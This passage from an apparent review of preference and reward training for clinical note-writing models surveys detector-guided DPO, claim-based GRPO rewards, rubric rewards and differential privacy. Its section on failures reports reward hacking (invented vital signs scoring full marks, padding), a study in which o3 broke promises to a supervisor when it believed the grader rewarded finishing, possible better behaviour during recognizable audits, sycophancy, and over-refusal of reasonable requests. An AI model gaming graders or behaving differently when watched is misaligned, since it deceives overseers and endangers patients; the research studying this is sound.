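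In *MentalHospital* (2026), clinicians read psychiatric consultations and picked the best of five evaluations of each, which produced 3,823 preference pairs. The pairs were used to train a model that judges consultations and notes, and the clinicians saw only cases on which that model had been uncertain. *From Feedback to Checklists* turns star ratings and comments from users of an AI scribe into checklists for evaluating notes. The model or the checklists could later help to train a note-writing model, but neither paper shows that such training works.

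Feedback described as human does not always come mainly from people. Nasimov, Abdusalomov and colleagues (2025) report in *PatientEase* that RLHF made rehabilitation instructions easier to read and more faithful to the original. Most of the feedback came from automatic scores and a panel of language models, and clinicians and patient educators checked only small batches. Leaving out the RLHF stage lowered the factual score from 92.1% to 85.1%, so the stage may well have helped, but mostly through AI feedback.

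Automatic preferences are also common in research on medical image reports. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) describes earlier systems that took their pairs from a database of existing reports or ranked a model's outputs with automatic measures. It also criticizes using ordinary DPO on whole reports, because two reports can differ in many clinically unimportant phrases, which obscure the few differences that matter. The same problem would apply to physicians' choices between long notes, which is an argument for also asking them to correct the errors, as Wang and colleagues did.

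None of these studies applied preference training to notes invented without a source. The closest result is the higher rating for logical consistency in the nursing notes, but there the original note described one real patient, and the model only had to preserve the details in that note. GatorTronGPT invents the patient as it writes, so it would have to keep new details consistent with the text it has already generated.

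## Replacing clinicians with automatic checkers

Training a model on fresh drafts takes far more judgements than a few physicians can supply. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a model write three notes per conversation in each of three passes through about 800 conversations, or about 7,200 notes in total. A physician spending five minutes on each note would need 600 hours to judge them all, and training would have to wait for each batch of verdicts. A reward model would be faster, but physicians would first have to make the choices it learns from. The team used GPT-4o as the judge instead.

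In the AI feedback rounds for LLaMA-Clinic, Gemini's note was always the preferred one, so the model could only learn to write more like Gemini. An automatic checker instead compares each note with its source and can find errors in any model's text, so AI feedback doesn't have to mean imitating another model.

### Detector-guided preference training

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* describes how to make preference pairs with such a checker. The task is to write discharge instructions from the hospital course, as in Hegselmann and colleagues' experiments. The method has five steps:

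1. An instructed model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, writes a draft.
2. A detector marks statements that the hospital course does not support.
3. The model revises the draft. It removes or corrects marked passages, keeps any that turn out to be accurate, and adds important facts that the draft left out.
4. The detector checks the revision, and the cycle repeats until the detector finds nothing more or the software reaches a fixed limit.
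5. DPO trains the model on pairs in which the revision is preferred and the original draft is rejected.

After training, the model writes its text in one pass, without a detector.

The team tried two detectors. MedCAT links the medical terms in both texts to standard vocabularies and flags unsupported or missing ones. The other is a language model with written rules about what counts as an error. The rules allow general advice, such as calling a doctor if symptoms get worse, but an instruction to wear a sling for six weeks is an error if the hospital course gives no duration.

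Two clinicians, who did not know which model had written each text, marked the errors independently, and the team then resolved their disagreements:

| | Unsupported statements | Contradicted facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| SFT on clinicians' texts | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision with the prompted detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
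| Preference training on MedCAT revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Preference training roughly halved the total number of errors, but only by reducing unsupported statements, which fell from 21 to 7. Contradicted facts stayed at 8, more than half of the remaining errors. They can be just as dangerous as unsupported statements, for instance if the instructions tell a patient to keep taking a drug that the doctor has stopped.

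A model can avoid many unsupported statements by learning a general habit of leaving out what the source doesn't mention. To avoid a contradiction, it has to get a particular fact right, and those facts differ from patient to patient. Revision corrected most contradictions even without a detector, probably because the model had a second chance to compare its draft with the source. So the preferred texts probably included such corrections, but the trained model did not learn to get the facts right the first time. The counts are small, though, and the team doesn't report how many texts they cover, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

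A model could also reduce its errors by writing less. The clinicians' average relevance rating rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5, which suggests that the trained model did not simply drop important content, but nobody counted the missing facts.

GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in 2025, made 36 errors with prompting alone, more than the untrained Llama. But the clinicians rated its texts higher than the preference-trained model's for coherence (4.73 against 4.28) and fluency (4.73 against 4.05), so well-written text was again not reliably accurate.

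The training also cut the errors of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 26 to 13, but a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters only improved from 15 to 13. One clinician counted all the errors for both models.

### Correcting drafts or planting errors

Revision without a detector left slightly more errors than the first drafts had. Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) had already found in *SYNFAC-EDIT* that language models were unreliable at correcting clinical text. They wanted to train on clinicians' edits, but privacy rules make these hard to obtain, so they used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imitate them.

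They made some pairs by having GPT add errors to a clinician's discharge instructions, and used the damaged version as the rejected text. They made others by having GPT correct a weaker model's summary, and used the corrected version as the preferred text. A doctor and two medical students then compared the versions of ten examples. They preferred GPT-4's damaged text to the original in only 7% of judgements, as intended. But they preferred its corrected text to the original in only 27%, so most of those pairs would have taught a model the wrong preference.

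The planted errors also worked better than corrected drafts for training Llama 2. Two medical students reviewed 50 summaries and chose between each model's text and that of a version trained only with SFT. Llama 2 trained with GPT-4's planted errors won 60% of these comparisons after DPO and 74% after SALT, which lines up a draft with its edited version. With so few summaries, the 60% could be due to chance. Llama 2 did clearly worse than the SFT version when it learned from corrected drafts, but the much weaker GPT-2 improved with either kind of pair.

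However, GPT generated the planted errors, and the model being trained may make different ones. The preferred texts were also the clinicians' originals, which often contain facts missing from the source. The detector method avoids both problems by starting from the model's own drafts and marking where to look for errors.

### Invented earlier exams in X-ray reports

The detector experiment does not show whether DPO itself reduced the errors or the revised texts were better examples. To find out, the team would have had to train another model with SFT on the same revisions. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, made this comparison for chest X-ray reports.

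Radiologists often compare an X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, and may write that the heart is unchanged. A model trained on their reports learns to write this too, even when it receives only the current image. Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-4 remove such comparisons from real reports. For example, it changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present" (consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). It also deleted lines that contained only a comparison. This gave them 19,806 pairs of original and edited reports, with the edited report marked as preferred.

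Most lines were the same in both versions, but standard DPO gives every token equal weight. The team therefore also tried giving the unchanged lines half weight or no weight. Software counted references to earlier exams in reports on 1,383 examinations, and a radiologist or radiology resident read the reports on 33 of them:

| | References per report, counted by software | References per report, counted by experts | Reports with a major error |
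|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.34 | 0.97 | 64% |
| SFT on edited reports | 1.28 | 0.97 | 61% |
| DPO, all lines at full weight | 0.42 | 0.52 | 64% |
| DPO, unchanged lines at half weight | 0.28 | 0.30 | 85% |
| DPO, unchanged lines ignored | 0.39 | 0.39 | 70% |

Banerjee and colleagues' figures show that partly cleaned data did not remove the invented exams, which is narrower than their conclusion that better data alone cannot. GPT-4 missed about 40% of the references to earlier exams. The team estimates that the edited reports still contained about 1.2 lines each that mentioned an earlier exam, close to the SFT model's 1.28, so the model was imitating its examples accurately. SFT on fully cleaned reports might have worked much better.

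DPO works better when the checker is imperfect because it learns from the difference between the original and edited reports. The originals contained about three such lines each, so even with incomplete editing the pairs consistently favoured fewer references, and the model produced fewer than the edited reports contained.

The version with the fewest invented exams also had the most reports with a major error, 28 of 33 compared with 21 before training. The sample is small, but one of the automatic measures of clinical accuracy also fell significantly for this version. Removing one kind of hallucination may make the rest of a report less accurate.

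*Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* describes a newer way to focus the training on facts. A checker lists findings that are made up, missing or reversed in the model's report. GPT-4o then corrects these errors but keeps the model's wording, so the two versions differ mainly in their facts. Training one model on such pairs raised its F1 score for 14 abnormalities from 0.627 to 0.645. Training it on pairs made without the checker lowered the score to 0.615, so badly made pairs can be worse than no preference training. These scores are all automatic, with no ratings by radiologists.

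### Claim-based rewards

Jhaveri and colleagues' method gives every note a score instead of pairing it with another. Before training, GPT-4o lists the separate factual claims in each conversation, for example that the patient is allergic to sulfa. It later splits each generated note into claims in the same way. From these claims, the software calculates the note's precision, P, and recall, R. The reward is the F1 score on a scale from 0 to 10:

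r = 10 × 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

The model learns from these rewards through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In place of PPO's critic, GRPO uses the average reward, r̄, of several notes for the same conversation. With k notes, y₁ to yₖ, for conversation x, the software adjusts the model, π, to increase:

(1 ÷ k) × ∑ ln π(yⱼ | x) × (rⱼ − r̄), for j from 1 to k

Training makes a note more probable if its reward is above the average, because the last factor is then positive, and less probable if its reward is below the average. Jhaveri and colleagues used three notes per conversation.

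Suppose GPT-4o finds 20 claims in a conversation, and the model writes these three notes:

| | Claims in the note | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 6.7 | −0.6 |
| Note B | 15 | 14 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 8.0 | +0.8 |
| Note C | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 7.0 | −0.2 |

The average reward is 7.2, so only note B becomes more probable. Note A contains nothing false, but gets the lowest reward because it leaves out half the claims. If precision were the only reward, note A would get the highest reward. *G-CARL* (2026), which uses claim checks to train a model that explains medical reports to patients, also warns that rewarding precision alone may favour very short answers.

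Note C has six unsupported claims, yet training would have made the model more likely to write it if the other two notes had been worse. To limit this problem, the team tried setting the reward to zero for any note with an F1 score below 0.6. Note C would still pass, with a score of 0.7. If all three notes in a set score below 0.6, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. This version scored almost the same after two passes over the data as the version without the threshold did after three.

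The method improved an instructed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. On separate test conversations, precision rose from 0.844 to 0.899, so the share of unsupported claims fell by about a third, from 15.6% to 10.1%. Recall rose from 0.646 to 0.692, so the notes still left out about three in ten of the claims. On ACI-BENCH, which the team did not use for training, precision rose from 0.886 to 0.908 and recall from 0.652 to 0.697.

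Some of the omissions may be harmless, since a good note doesn't include everything a patient mentions. But the reward gives a long-healed sprain the same weight as a drug allergy, so recall alone does not show whether the missing claims mattered.

No clinician judged the results. The precision and recall scores come from the same kind of GPT-4o check as the rewards, so the model may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4o tends to accept. The team also had GPT-5 compare notes from before and after training, and it preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity. According to the abstract, it also preferred them for factuality, but the results section describes the two as almost equal.

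*Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a related system that bases the reward on medical concepts instead of whole claims. The reward was also the official score of the competition the system entered, so a better score doesn't show that the notes improved in other ways.

### Giving important facts more weight

In *ASCRIBE*, Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026) extended claim-based rewards to Thai notes. Because some facts matter more than others, they worked with physicians to define six levels of clinical significance. Facts that affect the diagnosis rank highest, followed by facts that affect treatment and facts that every record must include, such as drug allergies. Irrelevant details rank lowest.

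The model first lists the facts in the conversation, each with a short supporting quotation and a level, and then writes the note. GRPO rewards it for finding the right facts, assigning the right levels, following the format, and writing a complete and accurate note. A wrong level can therefore reduce its reward even if the note reads well.

The team used this method to train a small Gemma model on synthetic conversations. On real Thai consultations, the trained model matched Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro in factual precision and beat it by more than 10 points in completeness. Language models judged both qualities, using the same two measures that had served as rewards in training. The team had already compared these judges with physicians, which makes their scores more credible than an untested judge's. However, a judge that agrees with physicians on ordinary notes may still be less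 accurate on notes from a model trained to score well with it.

All of these checks need a source. When a model writes an invented note from a plan, as in the NHS England system, the plan could be the source. A passage that GatorTronGPT generates from a seed has no source beyond its first few words, so a checker would have to compare the passage's claims with one another, which none of these teams tried.

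### Physicians' rubrics as rewards

Physicians can write a rubric for qualities that a comparison with the source cannot show, such as whether a response is clear, suits its reader or asks for missing information. A language model can then grade thousands of responses against the rubric. HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric that gives points for desirable content and subtracts points for undesirable content. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the score is the total of these points divided by the maximum positive points. If a rubric offers 20 points and an answer earns 12 but loses 4 for a dangerous suggestion, its score is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%.

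HealthBench began as a test, but developers now also use its rubrics for training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 of the conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. Training this way still requires a physician-written rubric for every conversation.

Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, reduced this work by grouping similar rubric items. For example, an item forbidding made-up laboratory results and one requiring accurate patient details both express the principle that an answer should stay faithful to the evidence. Software proposed the groups and experts refined them into 29 general criteria. For each request, a language model picks the relevant criteria, so those about the structure of a clinical note apply only when the user wants one. An answer scores +1 for each desirable quality it has, −1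 for each fault and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average over the chosen criteria.

Models trained with these criteria did about as well as models trained with the original rubrics. The team tested them against physicians' rubrics for separate conversations rather than its own 29 criteria. This test is fairer than that of Jhaveri and colleagues, who used the same measure for training and testing. However, a language model still graded the team's test.

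Physicians' revisions improved the rubrics only modestly in *ClinAlign*. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric for each question, and physicians corrected it until two of them agreed. Lyu and colleagues then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with different versions of the rubrics:

| Rubrics used for training | HealthBench-Hard | All of HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2% | 46.9% |
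| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9% | 51.0% |
| Rubrics based on 119 general principles | 24.4% | 51.1% |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2% | 52.9% |

On the hard questions, the drafts alone produced most of the gain, and physicians' revisions added only 1.7 points. The revisions added 4.1 points on HealthBench as a whole. On a separate test of safety and ethics, the model trained with the drafts scored higher (85.3% compared with 81.7%). But the drafts also relied on physicians, because GPT-5.1 was shown which of two answers they had preferred when it wrote them. The results suggest that physicians' time is better spent on principles that apply to many questions than on correcting each rubric.

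The grader also limits what a good rubric can achieve, because a model in training can learn to exploit the grader's errors. The model that graded answers during training agreed with GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual grader, on 87.6% of rubric items.

### Who sets the standard and who verifies the gain

Clinicians can define what counts as a good text before training, check the results afterwards, or do both. The methods differ in where they use them:

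| Method | Who or what sets the standard | What training targets | Who or what verified the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector-guided training | Medical vocabularies or written rules | Statements the source doesn't support | Clinicians who did not know which model wrote each text |
| Planted errors | Clinicians' original texts | Errors added by GPT | Two medical students |
| Edited X-ray reports | GPT-4, with keywords from radiologists | References to earlier exams | Software, and experts for 33 examinations |
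| Claim-based rewards | GPT-4o's list of claims | Unsupported and missing claims | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
| Claims with significance levels | Physicians' six levels and Gemini's lists of facts | Claims, their importance and the format | Language models compared with physicians |
| Rubric rewards | Physicians, often with a model's help | Criteria for a good answer | Language models |

The detector experiment offers the best evidence for notes, because its clinicians looked for specific errors and did not rely on the detector's output. Claim-based rewards also cover omissions, but the evidence for them is weaker. Clinicians could do a similar count of errors in much less time than they would need to judge every draft during training.

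In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model with GRPO on conversations with simulated patients. Another language model graded the conversations with a clinical rubric. Then 32 psychiatrists played patients in text conversations with the model from before and after training. Another 15 psychiatrists rated the transcripts without knowing which version had conducted each interview, and they rated the trained version higher overall in 76.7% of 60 matched pairs.

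After training, the automatic rubric score in simulated interviews nearly doubled, from 0.379 to 0.706. The psychiatrists' ratings of clinical skill rose less, from 2.32 to 3.04 out of 5. The two scales are not directly comparable, but both improved, and the automatic score probably overstated the size of the improvement. The trained version also conducted much longer interviews, with a median of 60 turns compared with 8, which probably explains much of its advantage in taking a history.

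The raters also checked for invented details, including symptoms that the model's summary recorded as present or absent although nobody had discussed them. They found them in 5 of 60 interviews by the original model and 1 of 60 by the trained one, a difference that could be due to chance.

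## How feedback training goes wrong

Feedback training makes a model produce more of whatever scores well. Any gap between a note's score and its real quality, whether caused by a hurried physician or a faulty checker, therefore matters more as training continues. Training can also make the notes less varied and expose patients' details, even if every judgement is sound.

### Notes that need little editing

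Suppose a doctor listens to a patient's lungs but doesn't say what she hears. One draft of the visit note leaves out the lung examination, and another states that the lungs are clear. The doctor has to add a sentence to the first, but the second looks finished, so a rater who wants the draft that is quicker to sign will choose the second. Training will then make invented normal findings more common.

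The evidence for this in clinical notes is indirect. LLaMA-Clinic's scores for readiness and accuracy are too close together to show it. But in the chatbot comparisons that Elhassan and colleagues examined, clinicians often chose an answer that was no more accurate than the one they rejected.

A developer could test physician raters by adding a false statement to one of two drafts, polishing that draft's wording, and counting how often the physicians prefer it. They would probably be more careful if they marked errors against the transcript before choosing.

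### Invented vital signs

Automatic checkers can also favour notes that look complete. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write notes from ACI-BENCH conversations. Their checker, a Qwen3 model twice the size, gave each of nine parts of a note, including the vital signs, up to 2 points for completeness. GPT-5.6 Terra, a much stronger model, stood in for physicians by rating each note's overall quality and counting invented values.

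In one conversation, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked completely normal. A model trained against the checker wrote a note with a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and exact values for breathing rate, temperature and oxygen. The checker gave the note 18 points out of 18.

The team then tried to repair the checker before training a new model against it. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the checker's rubric after seeing eight notes with the scores from both the checker and the stronger model. In one version of the experiment, the eight notes came from the untrained model. In the other, they came from a trial model that the team had already trained against the faulty checker. These are the results after 128 training updates:

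| | Untrained model | Checker repaired with the untrained model's notes | Checker repaired with the trial model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality (0 to 1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Completeness according to the original checker (0 to 1) | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

The untrained model rarely invents several vital signs in one note, so a sample of eight has only about a 12% chance of including such a note. The trial model had learned to exploit the checker, so its notes exposed the fault. The team also favoured notes that the trial model was unlikely to write, a method they call envelope sampling. This helps if the checker has a second fault, such as underrating ordinary good notes that the trial model has stopped writing.

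The wording of the repaired rubrics mattered too. One rubric based on the untrained model's notes warned against invented values, but a section with an unsupported claim could still get 1 point while an empty section got 0, so a model could score higher by inventing a value than by leaving the section empty. The rubrics based on the trial model's notes gave the minimum score for any invented number.

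A short trial would have missed the problem, because after 32 updates both versions invented three or more vital signs in only 0.5% of notes. The size of the later difference is uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 41 percentage points, and no physician checked the notes. However, the difference was in the same direction in all three runs.

### Rubrics that reward additions

Even a more detailed rubric can miss a lot in answers to medical questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the checker and compared the checker's verdicts with those of three stronger models. All three rejected 39% of the rubric points that the checker had newly credited at first, and 65% by the end of training. The checker typically erred by giving credit when an answer met only half of a requirement or implied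 something without stating it.

With a better checker, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, but the answers still got worse in other ways. The three stronger models chose the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when they judged by the rubric, but chose the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

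Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics leave too much out. About 90% of the points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and fewer than 9% were for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what a good one should contain.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem more to adding up rubric points. Training raised Qwen3-4B's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One such criterion is whether an answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

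Before training, the team edited the model's answers to see how the rubric-based reward changed. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. A model can therefore make up for omitting the most important recommendation by mentioning several minor items.

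When the team grouped the same criteria so that an answer earned points only by meeting every criterion in a group, the score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it, and a stronger drift penalty helped only by preventing the model from learning. The way points are combined evidently causes part of the loss, but most of it remained, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could also be right. Language models applied the physicians' criteria in this experiment, and clinicians applying them might find a larger or smaller loss.

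These failures are easiest to detect with a judge that doesn't see the rubric, or with criteria not used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that takes less compute. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and software measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. Once it stops shrinking, further training is probably teaching the model to exploit the checker. This measure can't reveal faults in the rubric itself.

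### Padding and omission

A direct penalty for false statements also encourages a model to pad its answers or leave things out. The penalty is usually the share of an answer's statements that are false, and *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a Chinese medical model, names two ways to reduce it. If 2 of 10 statements are false, adding 10 true but trivial ones lowers the share from 20% to 10% without correcting anything. The model can also write less and omit anything it might get wrong. In a clinical note, it might omit a drug dose that the patient mentioned unclearly.

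Baichuan's developers merge statements with the same meaning before counting them, so a model gains nothing by repeating itself. They also weight each statement by how closely it matches a sentence in the answer, but a trivial statement with its own sentence could still get a high weight. To discourage overcautious answers, they apply less than 1% of the penalty for false statements when the task score is 0.75 out of 1, and more than 99% when it is 0.95. This protects a model that is still learning, but it barely penalizes false statements in mediocre answers.

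Other teams have had some success with rewards that count both errors and omissions, as Jhaveri and colleagues did with claim recall in notes. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), adding precision to a medical rubric's reward cut answer length by more than half and left recall almost unchanged. *ConRub-Med* (2026) compares yes-or-no scoring with a version that subtracts points for incorrect content. Yes-or-no scoring produced higher rewards in training (about 0.79 compared with 0.75) but a lower average on medical tests (49.3 compared with 51.5).

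The simplest check on a note-writing model is to keep a fixed list of facts that its notes must not omit, such as allergies, doses and follow-up dates, and to count omissions separately from the reward.

### Following the grader

A model can learn to invent vital signs without representing the grader, because training can make notes with invented vital signs more probable. A more capable model may also learn that a grader exists and adjust its output to what the grader seems to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

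One test fine-tunes two copies of the same model on invented documents. The first copy's documents state that the grader rewards finishing a task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second copy's documents state the reverse. Both copies then get a coding task that they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The team ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they stated that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap due to the grader's influence grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and this influence also tended to grow across 14 coding evaluations.

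None of these tasks involved clinical notes, and a small model trained with a few rounds of DPO may have little opportunity to learn about its grader. The risk is greater for note-writing tools built on large models trained with extensive reinforcement learning. Such a tool might write more carefully during an audit it can recognize than in daily use. A hospital could look for this by comparing audited notes with a random sample of ordinary notes that it checks only after they are written.

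### Agreement with false premises

People often like answers that agree with them, so preference training can teach a model to agree with its users, a habit called sycophancy. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of RLHF, points out that a model can easily appear helpful by assuming the user is right.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested this with drugs that have two names. Acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug, so a request such as "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than tylenol" has no truthful answer. All five models had matched such names almost perfectly in earlier tests, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 false requests. A small Llama 3 model complied with 47, and a larger one refused 21.

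The models refused much more often after the team told them in the prompt that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the relevant facts first. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the correct reason. When the small Llama model refused, it usually didn't explain that the drugs were the same.

Fine-tuning on 300 examples of refused requests worked without such hints. On cancer drugs not in the examples, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12% to 100%, and the small Llama model's from 30% to 99%. The improvement carried over to singers, writers and places with two names. Scores on ten general and medical tests hardly changed, but GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and the Llama model with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals, though a clinician whose reasonable request was refused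 might disagree.

These models had already finished training, so the experiment doesn't show which stage caused the sycophancy. Dandapanthula and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward with general-knowledge questions. Users stated a wrong answer before asking, and a judge model rewarded agreement with them. The answering model was wrong 3.1% of the time at first, and the team calculated that optimizing it for the judge's scores would raise this to 37.7%. The judge was deliberately bad, but a rater who merely leans towards agreement would push a model in the same direction.

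Sycophancy may affect patients more subtly than a wrong drug fact would. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* describes someone who fears catching HIV from a door handle. A sycophantic model may list unlikely ways this could happen and offer comfort, which can reinforce the fear that treatment is meant to reduce.

A scribe has to handle false statements differently from a chatbot. If a patient says that acetaminophen and Tylenol are different drugs, the history can correctly report that the patient thinks so. But listing them as two drugs in the plan would be an error, which could lead to a double dose. Developers can test for this by planting false statements in transcripts. They can also include similar true statements to check that the model doesn't reject everything.

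### Loss of variety

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's summaries more alike, both for the same text and across different texts. One reason is that training amplifies majority preferences. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves this for a choice between two outputs. If a proportion p of raters prefers output A, and the starting model writes A and B equally often, the best model under RLHF or DPO writes them in the ratio:

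A ÷ B = (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1 ÷ β)

Suppose 60% of clinicians reading invented notes prefer those about common diseases to those about rare ones. With β at 0.1, the ratio of common-disease to rare-disease notes would be 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58, so 98% of the model's notes would be about common diseases. With β at 0.5, the share would be 69%.

Preference training is not the only stage that reduces variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the openly available Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. They measured how much 16 answers to the same request differed in meaning, averaged over 15 general tasks. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety:

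| | Version trained to reason before answering | Version trained on broader data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38 | 34 |

SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both versions, and DPO removed much more from the version that still had more left. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of their variety. The training data therefore seem to matter as much as the method. The reasoning version was trained on the outputs of only two other models, which probably explains why it lost so much in SFT.

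Feedback training can make a model's text more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. In the reasoning model's stories, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counts of distinct words, such as those Peng and colleagues used for GatorTronGPT, would not detect this loss. A judge model still chose the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

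A collection of invented notes is useful only if its patients differ, whereas a grounded note needs little variety because its source should determine what it contains. Suppose 1% of a model's notes describe a certain rare disease, and these notes receive 0.2 points less reward than others, based on clinicians' preferences. With β at 0.1, feedback training would reduce their share to about 0.14%. A million notes would then contain about 1,400 examples of the disease for training a classifier, instead of 10,000. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that using uniform output as training data can cause systematic bias.

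Some of the lost variety came from bad outputs, so losing it is an improvement. In one set of programming tasks, Karouzos and colleagues found that only 38% of the reduction remained when they compared correct answers alone. The rest came from having fewer wrong answers. Similarly, it would be better for a model to invent fewer clinical notes in which varicose veins are treated with fentanyl.

Developers can also restore variety through training, though probably not through sampling alone. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that variety lost in training can't be restored at generation time alone, and they cite evidence that a higher temperature doesn't recover it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* reports more varied output from a modified form of preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are too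 varied rather than too uniform, and that fine-tuning can bring either kind closer to a target.

For invented notes, developers can avoid much of the problem by sampling diseases and ages at realistic rates, as the NHS England system does for allergies. The model then has to vary only the wording and the course of events. Developers can easily check whether this worked by comparing how often diagnoses, drugs and outcomes appear in the finished notes and in real ones.

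### Private training on preferences

Preference data can reveal as much about patients as the notes themselves. Training on a comparison of two draft notes from a real visit requires the transcript and both drafts. The model processes this text repeatedly and could memorize details from it, as models do from raw notes.

Bhujel's PrivMedChat is an attempt to limit this risk with differential privacy at every stage of training. The guarantee compares two training runs that differ in a single record. For any possible set of trained models:

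P(with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(without the record) + δ

A small ε means the record can hardly affect the outcome, so the trained model reveals little about that record. At ε = 1, the record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as probable. At ε = 7, the limit is about 1,100 times, a much weaker guarantee. The term δ allows the probability to exceed this limit by a small amount, here up to 0.00001.

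To achieve this, the software changes how the model learns from each batch of examples:

1. It calculates separately how each example would change the parameters.
2. It scales down any change above a fixed size, so no example can have an unusually large effect.
3. It adds up the changes and adds random noise.
4. It updates the model with the noisy result.

PrivMedChat uses this procedure for SFT, the reward model, and both the language model and the critic in PPO. Each stage uses part of the total ε.

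Bhujel trained the system on online conversations between doctors and patients and tested it partly on 500 biomedical research questions with the answers "yes", "no" or "maybe":

| | Untrained | PPO without privacy | PrivMedChat, ε = 1 | PrivMedChat, ε = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions correct | 55.4% | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.6% |
| Correct when the answer was "yes" | 100% | 82.6% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
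| Correct when the answer was "no" | 0.6% | 52.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Perplexity on doctors' answers | 37.3 | 20.1 | 25.3 | 24.5 |

On these questions, the private versions gained nothing from training and answered "yes" to almost everything. They predicted doctors' answers better than the untrained model did, but not as well as the non-private version. A panel of three language models gave PrivMedChat a higher overall rating (2.86) than a non-private model trained only with SFT (2.40). The panel did not rate the non-private PPO model, so the effect of privacy on conversation quality remains unclear.

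The measured privacy benefit was also small. Bhujel tried six ways of guessing whether a conversation had been in the training data, and all did little better than chance, even against the non-private models. None of the models reproduced any of the 25 canaries. PrivMedChat adds the formal limit, which also covers attacks nobody has tried yet.

That limit applies to single training examples, not to patients. If a hospital's data contained ten conversations with the same patient, the ε for that patient could be up to ten times as large. The hospital would have to group the data by patient or accept a weaker guarantee for patients who visit often, who also tend to have the most sensitive records.

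### Signs and checks

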